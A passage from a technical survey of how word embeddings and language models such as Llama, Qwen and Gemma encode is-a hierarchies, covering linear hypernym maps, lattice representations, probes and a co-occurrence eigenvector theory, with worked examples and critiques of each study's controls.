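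Even that would not show that the geometry depends on the is-a relation. Cooking words include baking words, such as *flour*, *oven* and *knead*, but an oven is not a kind of baking. If nested topics like these gave right angles and held-out scores as good as those for animals and birds, the tests would be detecting groups of words that people use together, whether or not they form a taxonomy.

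## Recovering is-a relations as linear maps and as shared attributes

If a model's vectors encode the is-a relation, a simple function may map the vector for bird to the vector for animal. Unlike a distance, such a function has a direction, from the specific concept to the general one. Researchers can also test it on individual pairs of concepts.

### From one offset to many maps

The simplest way to model the is-a relation is as a fixed offset, a vector c that can be added to any hyponym's vector to get its hypernym's. This cannot work exactly, because if bird + c and fish + c both equal animal, bird and fish have the same vector. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings*, found that some hyponym-hypernym pairs have similar offsets in Word2Vec vectors trained on a Chinese encyclopedia. The offset from prawn to shrimp resembled the one from goldfish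 to fish, but not the one from carpenter to labourer.

They therefore replaced the offset with a matrix Φ, chosen to minimise the average of ‖Φx − y‖² over pairs of a hyponym x and its hypernym y. A matrix can send two different vectors to the same place. In the perpendicular-link layout, a single matrix can map every concept below the root to its parent. It sends each link's unit vector to the unit vector of the link above it, and the topmost links' vectors to 0. Bird is e₂ + e₅, so it goes to 0 + e₂, which is animal, and animal goes to 0, which is organism.

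With real word vectors, Fu and colleagues got better results by grouping pairs with similar offsets and fitting a separate matrix to each group than by fitting one matrix to all pairs. They used 20 groups for direct pairs and 5 for indirect ones. They separated the two kinds because a word like dragonfly has both a direct hypernym (insect) and an indirect one (animal), and a single matrix can map it to only one point. To judge a new pair, they applied the matrix of the group with the nearest offset and accepted the pair if the result was close enough to the proposed hypernym. They also accepted pairs that followed from others by transitivity.

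This gave an F1 score of 73.7%, barely above the 73.2% from extending a hand-built thesaurus with Wikipedia's categories. The method did worst on pairs with very similar vectors, finding only 9.5% of those with a cosine similarity above 0.8. For example, it missed the link between the plant genus Aconitum and its family, Ranunculaceae, whose vectors had a similarity of 0.90. So two concepts can be close together, as adjacent concepts in a tree should be, while the is-a relation between them is hard to recover.

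### Maps from the model's own computation

A matrix fitted to known answers may owe its success to the fitting. Sakata and colleagues instead estimate their maps from what the language model computes when it predicts a parent. Let s be the child's hidden state at an earlier layer and F(s) the parent's hidden state that the model produces at a later one. F is not linear, but near any one example its Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives, describes how a small change in s changes the output. Averaging the Jacobians from eight examples gives a matrix W, and averaging the remainders gives a constant b, so the map is

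R(s) = Ws + b.

Each domain and depth has its own map, so the map from cities to countries differs from the map from countries to regions.

To compare parents with children, Sakata and colleagues invert the map using a low-rank inverse W†, which keeps only the directions that W transmits most strongly (160 of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). A full inverse would amplify noise. For example, if W multiplies one coordinate by 0.01, a full inverse turns an error of 0.1 in that coordinate into an error of 10. The parent's direction is the average of W†(o − b) over the parent's hidden states o, scaled to length 1. For a new child, the predicted parent is the one whose direction has the largest dot product with the child's hidden state.

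For example, Llama 3.1 8B's hidden state for Cairo has its largest dot product with the direction for Egypt. The next two steps, each using its own map, correctly give Northern Africa and then Africa. Africa was one of the held-out continents, so the maps were fitted without any African places, but computing Egypt's direction still requires hidden states for the name Egypt.

An error at one step does not carry over to the next. The method put the Chinese city of Leping in India, but the following steps gave Eastern Asia and Asia. India belongs to Southern Asia, so the second step cannot have started from the wrong answer. For dolphin, the first step correctly gave Cetacea, but the second gave fish instead of mammal. Feeding each answer into the next step would be a harder test. If every step were right 68% of the time, the average for locations in this model, and errors were independent,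 the method would get all three steps right 31% of the time.

### Swapping one parent for another

A parent's direction may identify its children without having any effect on what the model predicts. To test for an effect, Sakata and colleagues edit the child's hidden state at every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old),

where v_old and v_new are the directions for the original parent and the intended one, and β sets the size of the edit. Given "Paris is part of", they would subtract the direction for France and add the one for Germany. The edit succeeds if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France, even if some third country is more likely than either. An edit of this type changed Hank Aaron from a baseball player to a soccer player, but LeBron James remained a basketball player when the target was tennis.

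They compared the maps with two simpler ways to get a parent's direction. One averages the hidden states of the parent's children. The other trains a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, which had the advantage of seeing some of the test data. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of successful edits:

| Model and method | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
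|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, average | 0.47 / 0.43 | 0.36 / 0.07 | 0.60 / 0.24 | 0.63 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SVM | 0.64 / 0.49 | 0.37 / 0.11 | 0.75 / 0.46 | 0.87 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, maps | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.17 | 0.92 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.89 / 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, average | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.07 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
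| Llama 3.1 8B, SVM | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.32 | 0.72 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maps | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.35 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.57 |
| Qwen3 8B, average | 0.55 / 0.41 | 0.28 / 0.12 | 0.69 / 0.15 | 0.81 / 0.33 | 0.44 / 0.19 |
| Qwen3 8B, SVM | 0.61 / 0.38 | 0.31 / 0.17 | 0.73 / 0.28 | 0.88 / 0.49 | 0.50 / 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B, maps | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.56 / 0.32 | 0.93 / 0.51 | 0.98 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.41 |
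| Qwen3 14B, average | 0.47 / 0.55 | 0.29 / 0.17 | 0.58 / 0.19 | 0.56 / 0.50 | 0.42 / 0.15 |
| Qwen3 14B, SVM | 0.63 / 0.36 | 0.32 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.11 | 0.84 / 0.46 | 0.45 / 0.07 |
| Qwen3 14B, maps | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.51 / 0.24 | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.85 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.12 |

The maps are the most accurate method everywhere, but the accuracies are averaged across depths without correcting for chance, and the upper levels have few candidate parents. If Asia and Africa are the only candidates at the top step, guessing is right half the time.

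The maps also give the most successful edits in three of the four models. In the fourth, Qwen3 14B, simple averages do slightly better on locations and organisms. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the maps identify the right parent 76% of the time but change the model's answer as intended only 12% of the time. A direction that is good for reading the hierarchy can therefore be almost useless for editing it.

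Sakata and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 14B may not encode the information behind its predictions linearly. But when they used plain sentences instead of multiple-choice questions, edits with simple averages succeeded 79% of the time for locations and 54% for organisms. Averages are linear directions too, so the low rates with multiple-choice questions may have more to do with the prompt than with nonlinear encoding.

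### How much the domains share

Sakata and colleagues varied the rank of the inverse and got the best scores at about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose hidden states have 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions. They conclude that the hierarchy occupies a fairly small subspace. But the best rank also depends on noise, because W transmits each added dimension more weakly than the last, so the hierarchy could extend into dimensions too noisy to improve the scores.

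Applying one domain's map to another domain often kept accuracy fairly high, but edits became much less successful and almost never worked for some pairs of domains. Accuracy may have stayed high because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so any map between layers preserves much of what was already there. Testing a map for an unrelated relation, such as from countries to their currencies, would show how much of the accuracy comes from this alone.

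They also compared the subspaces directly. If the columns of V_A and V_B are perpendicular unit vectors that span two subspaces of dimension r, their overlap is

(1/r) ‖V_Aᵀ V_B‖²,

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Random subspaces of dimension 160 in a space of 4,096 have an expected overlap of 160/4,096, or about 0.04. Overlap was consistently lower between domains than within them, which agrees with the failed edits.

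Yet Sakata and colleagues report that the parents' directions have a similar arrangement in every domain. In two-dimensional plots, the directions cluster by subtree and then separate by depth. To measure the similarity, the researchers used persistent homology, which grows a ball around every point and records the radii at which separate groups merge and loops appear or close. A Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of radii must move to match another.

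The distance was typically 0.3 to 2.5 between two hierarchical domains and about 4.3 between a hierarchical domain and a comparison set. The comparison sets were random vectors and the hidden states of nouns from programming questions, business reviews, film reviews and the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English. The comparison is a baseline rather than a significance test, and the baseline may be unfair.

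However, persistent homology depends on scale. For points at 0, 1 and 5 on a line, the balls first touch at radii 0.5 and 2, but if the points are ten times further apart, the radii are 5 and 20. The parents' directions all have length 1, whereas the nouns' vectors came directly from the model, and Sakata and colleagues do not mention rescaling them. The hierarchical domains may therefore resemble each other partly because they went through the same processing. Applying that processing to a hierarchy with shuffled parents would be a better control.

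### Concepts as regions

A linear map assigns each concept one parent, but a bird of prey is both a bird and a predator. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) allows for multiple parents by defining concepts through their attributes. Each attribute m, such as "can fly", has a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m, and an object with vector v has the attribute if v · d_m ≥ τ_m. A concept is the region where a set of these conditions all hold. A more specific concept has more conditions and so occupies a smaller region. If the attribute directions are linearly independent, moving the origin can set every threshold to 0.

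Suppose the first coordinate represents flying, the second hunting, and both thresholds are 0. Dove is at (1, −1), wolf at (−1, 1) and eagle at (1, 1). The region for flying contains dove and eagle, and the region for hunting contains wolf and eagle.

The meet of two concepts is the most general concept that lies within both, and it has the attributes of both. For example, the meet of flying animals and hunters is the concept of animals that both fly and hunt, such as the eagle. The join of two concepts is the most specific concept that covers both, and it keeps only the attributes they share. The join of eagle and wolf is hunters. In this lattice, eagle lies beneath both flying animals and hunters, even though neither contains the other. A tree does not allow this.

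Xiong proves that directions and thresholds of this type always produce a lattice. The result is a standard one about tables of objects and attributes and would hold even for random directions, so the evidence has to come from the match with WordNet. To measure it, Xiong describes each concept by its average projection onto every attribute direction, scaled to length 1. If a and b are the profiles of concepts A and B, the degree to which A is a kind of B is

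Σ φ(b_m) σ(a_m) / Σ φ(b_m),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) and the sums run over the attributes. The score is high if A has the attributes that are prominent in B. With a profile of (1, 0) for flying animals and (0.71, 0.71) for eagle, eagle scores 0.67 as a kind of flying animal, while flying animal scores 0.62 as a kind of eagle.

For five parts of WordNet, GPT-4o chose the attributes and decided which objects had them. The F1 scores below, in per cent, are for Llama 3.1 8B and compare directions fitted to separate objects with and without an attribute against a baseline built from simple averages:

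| Domain | Attributes, averages | Attributes, fitted | Is-a relations, averages | Is-a relations, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 63.7 | 82.5 | 66.7 | 77.1 |
| Plants | 63.3 | 82.4 | 63.8 | 70.4 |
| Food | 68.1 | 80.1 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| Events | 63.9 | 71.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 |
| Cognition | 68.4 | 75.0 | 56.8 | 69.6 |

Random directions scored between 33% and 50% on is-a relations. Results for Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B were mostly similar, although the fitted directions did worse than averages on plants in Mistral (57.1% against 60.5%). The scores are good evidence that attributes can help recover is-a relations, but they depend on GPT-4o's choice of attributes, some of which may be almost equivalent to a category name, as "has feathers" is to "bird".

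The evidence for a lattice instead of a tree is weaker. The animal data has 7,342 objects and 7,473 hypernym links, only 132 more than a tree of that size. In a tree, two concepts share a descendant only if one is beneath the other, and their meet is then the lower one. Xiong tested meet and join on 200 pairs of concepts per domain, each sharing an ancestor and a descendant, and the method ranked the right answers higher than both baselines did.

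The examples are less convincing. The top candidates for the meet of horse and zebra include pony, stallion and foal, but a pony is not a zebra. The printed formulas also appear to be reversed. They give the meet the smaller of the two projections for each attribute, although the meet should have the attributes of both concepts. With profiles of (1, 0) for flying animals and (0, 1) for hunters, this produces (0, 0), which means no tendency to fly or hunt.

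### One matrix for all nouns

The bilinear score that Cao and colleagues use, xᵀWy, is also a linear map in disguise. It applies Wᵀ to the vector of one word and takes the dot product with the other. But they fit only one matrix per relation, for nouns of every domain and depth, and test it on words absent from training. The probe has to choose among six relations and "unrelated". They subtract the score of a probe trained on random vectors, which leaves these results for hypernymy:

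| Vectors | Recognising hypernymy | Direction | Indirect pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText (one fixed vector per word) | 0.12 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| LLaDA 8B | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The first and last columns are differences in F1. For direction, the probe must answer "hypernym" for a pair and "hyponym" when the words are swapped. It did this for 25% of pairs with Llama, compared with 7% with random vectors.

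These scores are much lower than those of Sakata and colleagues, who set an easier task. They keep only facts that the model knows, supply the domain and depth, and need only pick the best parent from a list. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) also uses an easier task, with both words in one short sentence and equal numbers of pairs for each of five classes. Its linear probe recognised up to 75% of hypernym pairs and 84% of hyponym pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, again with no shared words between training and test.

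Diera and Scherp then added or removed small sets of sparse-autoencoder features. Adding features easily strengthened the signal for hypernymy. Removing them readily collapsed the signal for hyponymy but did little to suppress the one for hypernymy, so they infer that the model encodes hypernymy redundantly. They measured these effects on a probe, not on the model's output, so the experiments are weaker evidence about behaviour than the parent swaps.

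The last column of the table concerns transitivity. Cao and colleagues trained only on adjacent concepts, then tested on pairs two to nine links apart. Llama's advantage over random vectors stayed above 0.10 up to six links and disappeared by nine. They suggest that distant pairs have a different geometry, partly because a very general word such as "object" occurs in contexts that provide little information about a specific concept such as "gym".

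Such a decline would also occur in a perfect tree. In the perpendicular-link layout, the matrix for one link maps a noun at depth 8 to its parent at depth 7. The dot product of the parent with any ancestor of the noun equals that ancestor's depth, so the parent scores 7 and the ancestor five links above the noun scores 3. Many nouns on side branches from that ancestor also score 3, so the score can't distinguish the ancestor from them. Applying the matrix five times would give the right ancestor exactly. Poor scores on distant pairs therefore do not rule out a tree that a model could climb one link at a time.

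### Parents without distances

Finding such maps or shared attributes also doesn't show that distances between vectors match distances in the taxonomy. Suppose a model gave bird and fish the same vector. A map could still send both to animal, and swapping animal for plant could still change the model's answer for both, but the distance between bird and fish would be 0 instead of 2, and no probe could separate them. Maps that differ by depth constrain distances even less, because the vectors for countries need not be any particular distance from those for cities. The success with Cairo shows that Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states contain enough information to find the right parent at each of three steps, which doesn't require Cairo to be closer to Lagos, on the same continent, than to Lima.

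## Checking whether word co-occurrence explains the hierarchy

A geometry that matches a taxonomy may only reflect which words people use together. A text about owls is more likely to mention birds than flowers, so a model could place *owl* near *bird* without representing the is-a relation itself. Nava and Wyart derived the geometry that co-occurrence counts should produce for a taxonomy, then looked for it in simple word vectors and in Gemma 2B.

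### From word counts to vectors

Let P_ij be the probability that a pair of nearby words in a text consists of words i and j, and let P_i be the overall probability of word i. If words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The theory measures co-occurrence relative to this chance level:

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ( ½ (P_ij + P_i P_j) ).

M is 0 when two words occur together as often as chance predicts, and it always lies between −2 and 2. Two words that occur together three times as often as chance predicts have M = (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

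Nava and Wyart took their counts from English Wikipedia. They removed every word that is not a WordNet noun, then counted pairs up to 16 positions apart, giving closer pairs more weight. Since only nouns remain, 16 positions cover a much longer stretch of the original text, so the counts probably reflect shared topics more than shared phrases.

The link from counts to vectors comes from Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They simplified Word2Vec's training objective, gave each word one vector instead of two, and chose particular weights for the word pairs. Training then minimises

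Σ (w_i · w_j − M_ij)²,

so the dot product of two word vectors approximates the words' co-occurrence. The best solution uses the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue. When Karkada, Simon and colleagues trained the simplified model on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, its vectors closely resembled those of ordinary Word2Vec.

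Nava and Wyart compute the leading eigenvectors directly instead of training Word2Vec, and they use 2,048 of them to match the dimension of Gemma's vectors. Their "word2vec" results therefore come from a close mathematical substitute for Word2Vec.

### Co-occurrence falls with tree distance

The theory assumes that M depends only on the tree distance between two concepts, apart from noise. To check this, Nava and Wyart sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance from 0 to 6 and averaged M. The averages fell roughly exponentially, and the fitted curve, which they call a kernel, is

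f(d) = 1.967 × exp(−1.235 d).

| Tree distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(d) | 1.967 | 0.572 | 0.166 | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Co-occurrence relative to chance | 120 | 1.80 | 1.18 | 1.05 | 1.01 |

The last row converts each value of f back to a ratio. The value at distance 0 is high because a text that mentions owls once tends to mention them again. Adjacent concepts co-occur about 80% more often than chance, but concepts four links apart co-occur only about 1% more often.

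Concepts that are close together also tend to share a more specific ancestor, which could instead be the reason they co-occur. Nava and Wyart therefore compared pairs whose lowest common ancestor was at the same depth, and co-occurrence still fell with distance. But these results are averages over many pairs. The theory leaves out how much individual pairs differ from the averages, so its predictions hold for a particular taxonomy only if those differences are small.

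### Why swapping subtrees determines the eigenvectors

In the small tree, swapping bird and fish, or the entire plant and animal branches, leaves every distance unchanged. If M depends only on distance, these swaps also leave M unchanged, and this symmetry largely determines its eigenvectors.

Suppose a vector assigns 1 to bird, −1 to fish and 0 to every other concept. Multiplying it by M gives each concept f of its distance to bird minus f of its distance to fish. Flower gets f(4) − f(4), which is 0, and so does every other concept except bird and fish, because each is equally far from the two. Bird gets f(0) − f(2), and fish gets the negative of that. The result is the original vector multiplied by f(0) − f(2), so the contrast between bird and fish is an eigenvector of M.

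The contrast between the plant and animal branches involves two levels, since plant and animal can have different weights from the concepts below them. Multiplying by M can change the relative weights of the two levels, but the branches keep opposite signs and organism gets 0. Similarly, if a vector gives concepts at the same depth the same number, multiplying it by M produces another vector that does too.

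These types account for all seven dimensions: three for the depths, two for the plant–animal contrast, and one each for flower–tree and bird–fish. Theorem 1 generalizes this to regular trees with two children per concept. One can choose the eigenvectors so that each either depends only on depth, or contrasts the two subtrees below a single concept and is 0 elsewhere. Nava and Wyart extend the theorem to trees with more children per concept. The symmetry is exact only if all subtrees at the same depth have the same shape, which is not true of WordNet as a whole.

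Theorem 2 orders the eigenvectors by eigenvalue, assuming f is positive and decreases with distance. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth vector whose entries are all positive, because a matrix with positive entries has a leading eigenvector of this kind and contrasts have entries of both signs. Among the leading contrasts, those higher in the tree have eigenvalues at least as large as those lower down.

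The contrast that gives plant 1, animal −1 and every other concept 0 is comparable to the contrast between flower and tree, because both compare two siblings. But the plant–animal contrast can also give weight to the four concepts below plant and animal, and allowing this can only raise its largest eigenvalue. The eigenvectors therefore split the taxonomy from coarse to fine.

### The seven eigenvalues of the organism tree

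With the fitted kernel, the flower–tree and bird–fish contrasts both have the eigenvalue f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80.

For the contrast between branches, give plant the number p, flower and tree the number c each, and the animal branch the corresponding negatives. Multiplying by M gives

- plant: (f(0) − f(2)) p + 2 (f(1) − f(3)) c = 1.80p + 1.05c
- flower: (f(1) − f(3)) p + (f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)) c = 0.52p + 2.11c

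These must equal λp and λc for some eigenvalue λ. The two solutions are λ = 2.71, where p and c have the same sign, and λ = 1.20, where their signs differ. A similar calculation with three unknowns gives the depth vectors. The first five eigenvectors, scaled to length 1, are:

| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
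| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 1.73 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.35 |

The other two eigenvalues are 1.20 and 1.06. The first eigenvector varies only slightly, and only with depth. The fifth separates general concepts from specific ones more clearly, but its eigenvalue is so close to 1.80 that a little noise could mix it with the fine contrasts. The two fine contrasts share an eigenvalue, so any rotation within their plane is equally valid, and an eigenvector computed from real data may combine flower–tree with bird–fish.

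In a tree of 15 concepts, the same kernel gives the top contrast an eigenvalue of 3.36. The value 2.71 reappears for the two contrasts one level lower, and 1.80 reappears for the four contrasts two levels lower. In the simplified model of Karkada, Simon and colleagues, the time needed to learn an eigenvector is roughly inversely proportional to its eigenvalue, so a model trained only on these concepts would learn to separate plants from animals before it learned to separate birds from fish.

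This layout differs from both constructions that motivate the distance and norm tests. If the dot products equal f(d), every concept has the same squared norm, f(0), so vector length carries no information about depth. The squared distance between two concepts is 2(f(0) − f(d)), which gives distances of 1.67, 1.90, 1.96 and 1.98 for one to four links. These distances increase with the number of links, but flower is only 4% further from bird than fish is, a much smaller difference than in either construction. The rank correlation with tree distance can therefore be perfect even when the geometry barely distinguishes three links from four.

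### Tests on word vectors and on Gemma

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on their sampled trees of 15 concepts. For each tree, they computed the dot products between the real vectors and compared the k leading eigenvectors of that matrix with the k leading eigenvectors that the kernel predicts. The alignment score is the overlap measure that Sakata and colleagues used for subspaces. If the columns of U and V hold the two sets, it is

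g(k) = (1/k) ‖UᵀV‖².

The score averages k/15 if one of the two sets is random. Comparing spaces mostly avoids the problem of shared eigenvalues, because rotating bird–fish into flower–tree does not change the plane they span.

In the organism example, the leading vector represents depth in both the word2vec vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors, followed by the contrast between plants and animals and then finer contrasts. Alignment across the sampled trees was also well above a baseline in which Nava and Wyart shuffled the vectors among all the words. The result for Gemma held with and without whitening and did not depend on the exponential form of the kernel.

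The word2vec result is not a fully independent test, because Nava and Wyart fitted the kernel to Wikipedia co-occurrence counts and built the word2vec vectors from the same counts. It mainly shows that the average trend is strong enough to detect despite the noise in individual trees. Gemma provides the independent test, because its vectors come from next-token training on three trillion tokens.

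Shuffling across the whole vocabulary is also a weak control. Words from one taxonomy tend to be related, so most of their dot products are positive, which is enough to produce a leading eigenvector with only positive entries. Even if all the dot products in the small tree were equal, meaning the vectors contained no hierarchy, g(1) would still be 0.94. Nava and Wyart therefore added a stricter baseline that shuffles the same 15 vectors among the positions in the tree. The real alignment was above this baseline too. They could sample smaller trees of seven concepts under many more roots, and for these the alignment was above the baseline for most roots but not all.

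For each root, they sum g(k) − k/15 over k from 1 to 15, which gives at most 7. If a model matches only the first depth vector and the topmost contrast, and its other 13 directions are random, the expected sum is about 3.2, nearly half the maximum. A positive sum therefore does not show how far down the tree the match extends. The individual values of g(k) are more informative, as is a test restricted to the lower contrasts.

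### Right angles without a language model

The same kernel also reproduces the right angles between parent concepts and the steps to their children. Park and colleagues had derived these angles from how a concept vector should affect a model's predictions. Nava and Wyart built artificial vectors whose dot products follow f(d), then estimated concept vectors with Park and colleagues' method, including the separate 70% samples for parent and child. The cosines were close to 0 for true parents and far from 0 for random ones, as in Gemma. Even without noise, the angles were not exactly 90 degrees.

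These right angles appear only after averaging over many words. The kernel's vector for the single word *animal* is not orthogonal to the step from *animal* to *bird*: their dot product is f(1) − f(0) = −1.39, a cosine of −0.60. Averaging over nested sets of words can create right angles by itself, as the artificial categories in the section on orthogonality showed.

Scores on held-out words are a better test. Nava and Wyart report that held-out words score higher on their own concept than random words do, both in Gemma and in the artificial vectors, though the artificial scores vary more. But the kernel may not explain why Gemma's scores were close to 1. If a concept vector is the plain mean of 50 word vectors, and the words are all two links from each other and from a held-out word, the held-out word scores 0.82. If the distances are all four links, it scores only 0.26, because words that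 far apart have almost nothing in common under this kernel. Park and colleagues' estimator is not a plain mean, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests comparing the size of the scores as well as checking whether they exceed a baseline.

### Which explanation the match supports

Word co-occurrence is enough to produce the coarse-to-fine pattern and approximate right angles, so the pattern in Gemma's unembedding vectors is no reason to think the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart draw roughly this conclusion, and their evidence supports it.

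But the match does not show that co-occurrence is the cause. The symmetry argument depends only on the dot products, not on what produced them. In the perpendicular-link embedding of the small tree, the dot product of two concepts is the depth of their lowest common ancestor, so the dot products also stay the same when subtrees are swapped. The plant–animal contrast has an eigenvalue of 3.73 and the two finer contrasts have eigenvalues of 1, so this embedding also splits from coarse to fine, even though it uses no word counts. The alignment score is therefore evidence that Gemma's dot products have the symmetry of the tree, and co-occurrence is one plausible source of that symmetry.

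The departures from the average could distinguish between the two explanations. If *owl* and *forest* co-occur more than their tree distance predicts, a model shaped by co-occurrence should also place them closer than the tree predicts. Nava and Wyart compare word2vec and Gemma with the smooth kernel, which leaves out these departures. Comparing Gemma with word2vec pair by pair, after subtracting f(d) from both, would test the causal claim more directly.

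The theory also doesn't describe how a transformer, the type of network behind Gemma, learns its vectors. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) comes closer, with a study of a matrix that records which words ever follow each context in the training text. In its toy dataset, each sentence has the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The matrix's most important component separates plants from animals, and the second separates mammals from other animals. The model learns the more important components earlier, as in the word2vec theory.

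Their model is idealised too. It optimises each context's vector directly instead of computing it with a network, and the main result requires at least as many dimensions as words, while Gemma has far fewer. But it suggests a second statistical source for a taxonomy. *Apple* and *tulip* can both follow "The organism that grows roots is", even if no text mentions the two together. A language model may therefore group words because they can replace each other, and counts of nearby words capture this relationship only indirectly.

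The theory also does not fully cover words with several meanings. Nava and Wyart exclude most of them, and an unembedding vector, unlike a hidden state, cannot adapt to context. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied the months, which form a circle in many language models. *May* fits poorly because it is usually a verb. When a prompt made clear that it meant the month, the circle became more regular from layer to layer, which a theory of fixed word vectors cannot explain. Nava and Wyart also found a much weaker taxonomy signal in hidden states, so the theory accounts best for the unembedding vectors, the part of the model that most resembles Word2Vec.

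### Using word2vec as a baseline

Anyone who claims that a language model's geometry encodes a taxonomy should repeat the test on word2vec vectors for the same words. They should keep the concepts, splits and number of dimensions the same, and repeat any whitening, averaging or probe training. If word2vec does as well as the language model, word co-occurrence statistics are enough to explain the result.

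A better score for the language model is harder to interpret. The model may have learned something about the taxonomy that co-occurrence does not contain, or it may simply have been trained on more text. Training word2vec on the language model's training data would show which, but developers rarely publish that data. Two of the earlier experiments include a similar baseline. GloVe came close to the language models in Aspillaga and colleagues' test. In Cao and colleagues' test of hypernymy, fastText fell well short of Llama 3.1 8B, so the language model seems to add more in that test.

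The researcher can also ask whether tree distance predicts similarity in the model once co-occurrence is taken into account. The partial correlation introduced for word frequency works here too, with co-occurrence in place of frequency. Suppose tree distance has a correlation of −0.5 with similarity in the model and −0.6 with co-occurrence, and co-occurrence has a correlation of 0.7 with similarity. The partial correlation between tree distance and similarity is

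(−0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7) / √((1 − 0.36)(1 − 0.49)) = −0.14,

so most of the apparent effect of the taxonomy has gone. A Mantel test is again the right way to check significance.

Controlling only for how often the two words themselves co-occur isn't enough. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence between two months from their Wikipedia matrix and then computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months, apart from *May*, still formed a circle in the right order, because their co-occurrences with other words preserved it. For example, "ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

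*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) similarly traces word analogies to the leading eigenvectors of a co-occurrence matrix. The analogies remain even when researchers remove the sentences that contain both words of a pair. Taxonomic structure would probably remain too, because *robin* and *sparrow* would both appear near "nest", "wings" and "song" even if they never appeared together. The regression should therefore include both M and the dot products of the word2vec vectors, which combine evidence from the whole vocabulary.

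Noisy counts create the opposite problem, because the regression removes too little of the effect of co-occurrence. Suppose co-occurrence fully explains the link between taxonomy and similarity, and its true values have a correlation of 0.8 with similarity and −0.6 with tree distance. Similarity and tree distance then have a correlation of −0.48. If the measured counts have a correlation of only 0.7 with the true values, controlling for them still leaves a partial correlation of −0.33, although the taxonomy has no effect of its own. Rare words have the noisiest counts, so the analysis should report them separately. Running the analysis on artificial data with a known cause would show how large a leftover correlation to expect from noise alone.

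People write about birds and animals together partly because birds are animals, so co-occurrence contains real taxonomic information. Controlling for co-occurrence removes that information too, so a model could represent the taxonomy even if the leftover correlation were 0. The most useful pairs are those for which co-occurrence and taxonomy lead to different predictions. *Bird* and *nest* probably co-occur often but are far apart in WordNet, while two obscure species of beetle are close in WordNet but may never appear in the same article.

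### Geometry that a model may or may not use

The origin of a geometry is a separate question from whether the model uses it. Nava and Wyart write that this organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". A network could learn a taxonomy from word counts and then use it to answer questions. In Sakata and colleagues' experiments, replacing one parent's direction with another's often changed the model's answer, so at least some of the hierarchy in hidden states affects predictions.

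A model can also represent a concept, such as the months, with a clear geometry and not use that geometry for a calculation that seems to suit it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It doesn't rotate halfway round a circle of months, though that would be a natural method.

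They tested this by copying part of the hidden state from one prompt into another. When they copied the result of "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February, about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. When they copied from the question about August into an addition problem, the model output 14 or 114. Across all the month questions, copying into an addition problem produced the predicted sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month.

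The model had combined the two inputs by layer 18, but a probe could not reliably find a circle at that position in the text until layers 22 to 25. The circle was present at the word *August* throughout, so it may still help the model identify the month or convert the sum into an answer. The experiment shows that the model does not add by rotating around the circle. Showing this required editing the hidden states, because the circle looks the same whether or not the model rotates around it.

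## Testing whether properties pass down the taxonomy

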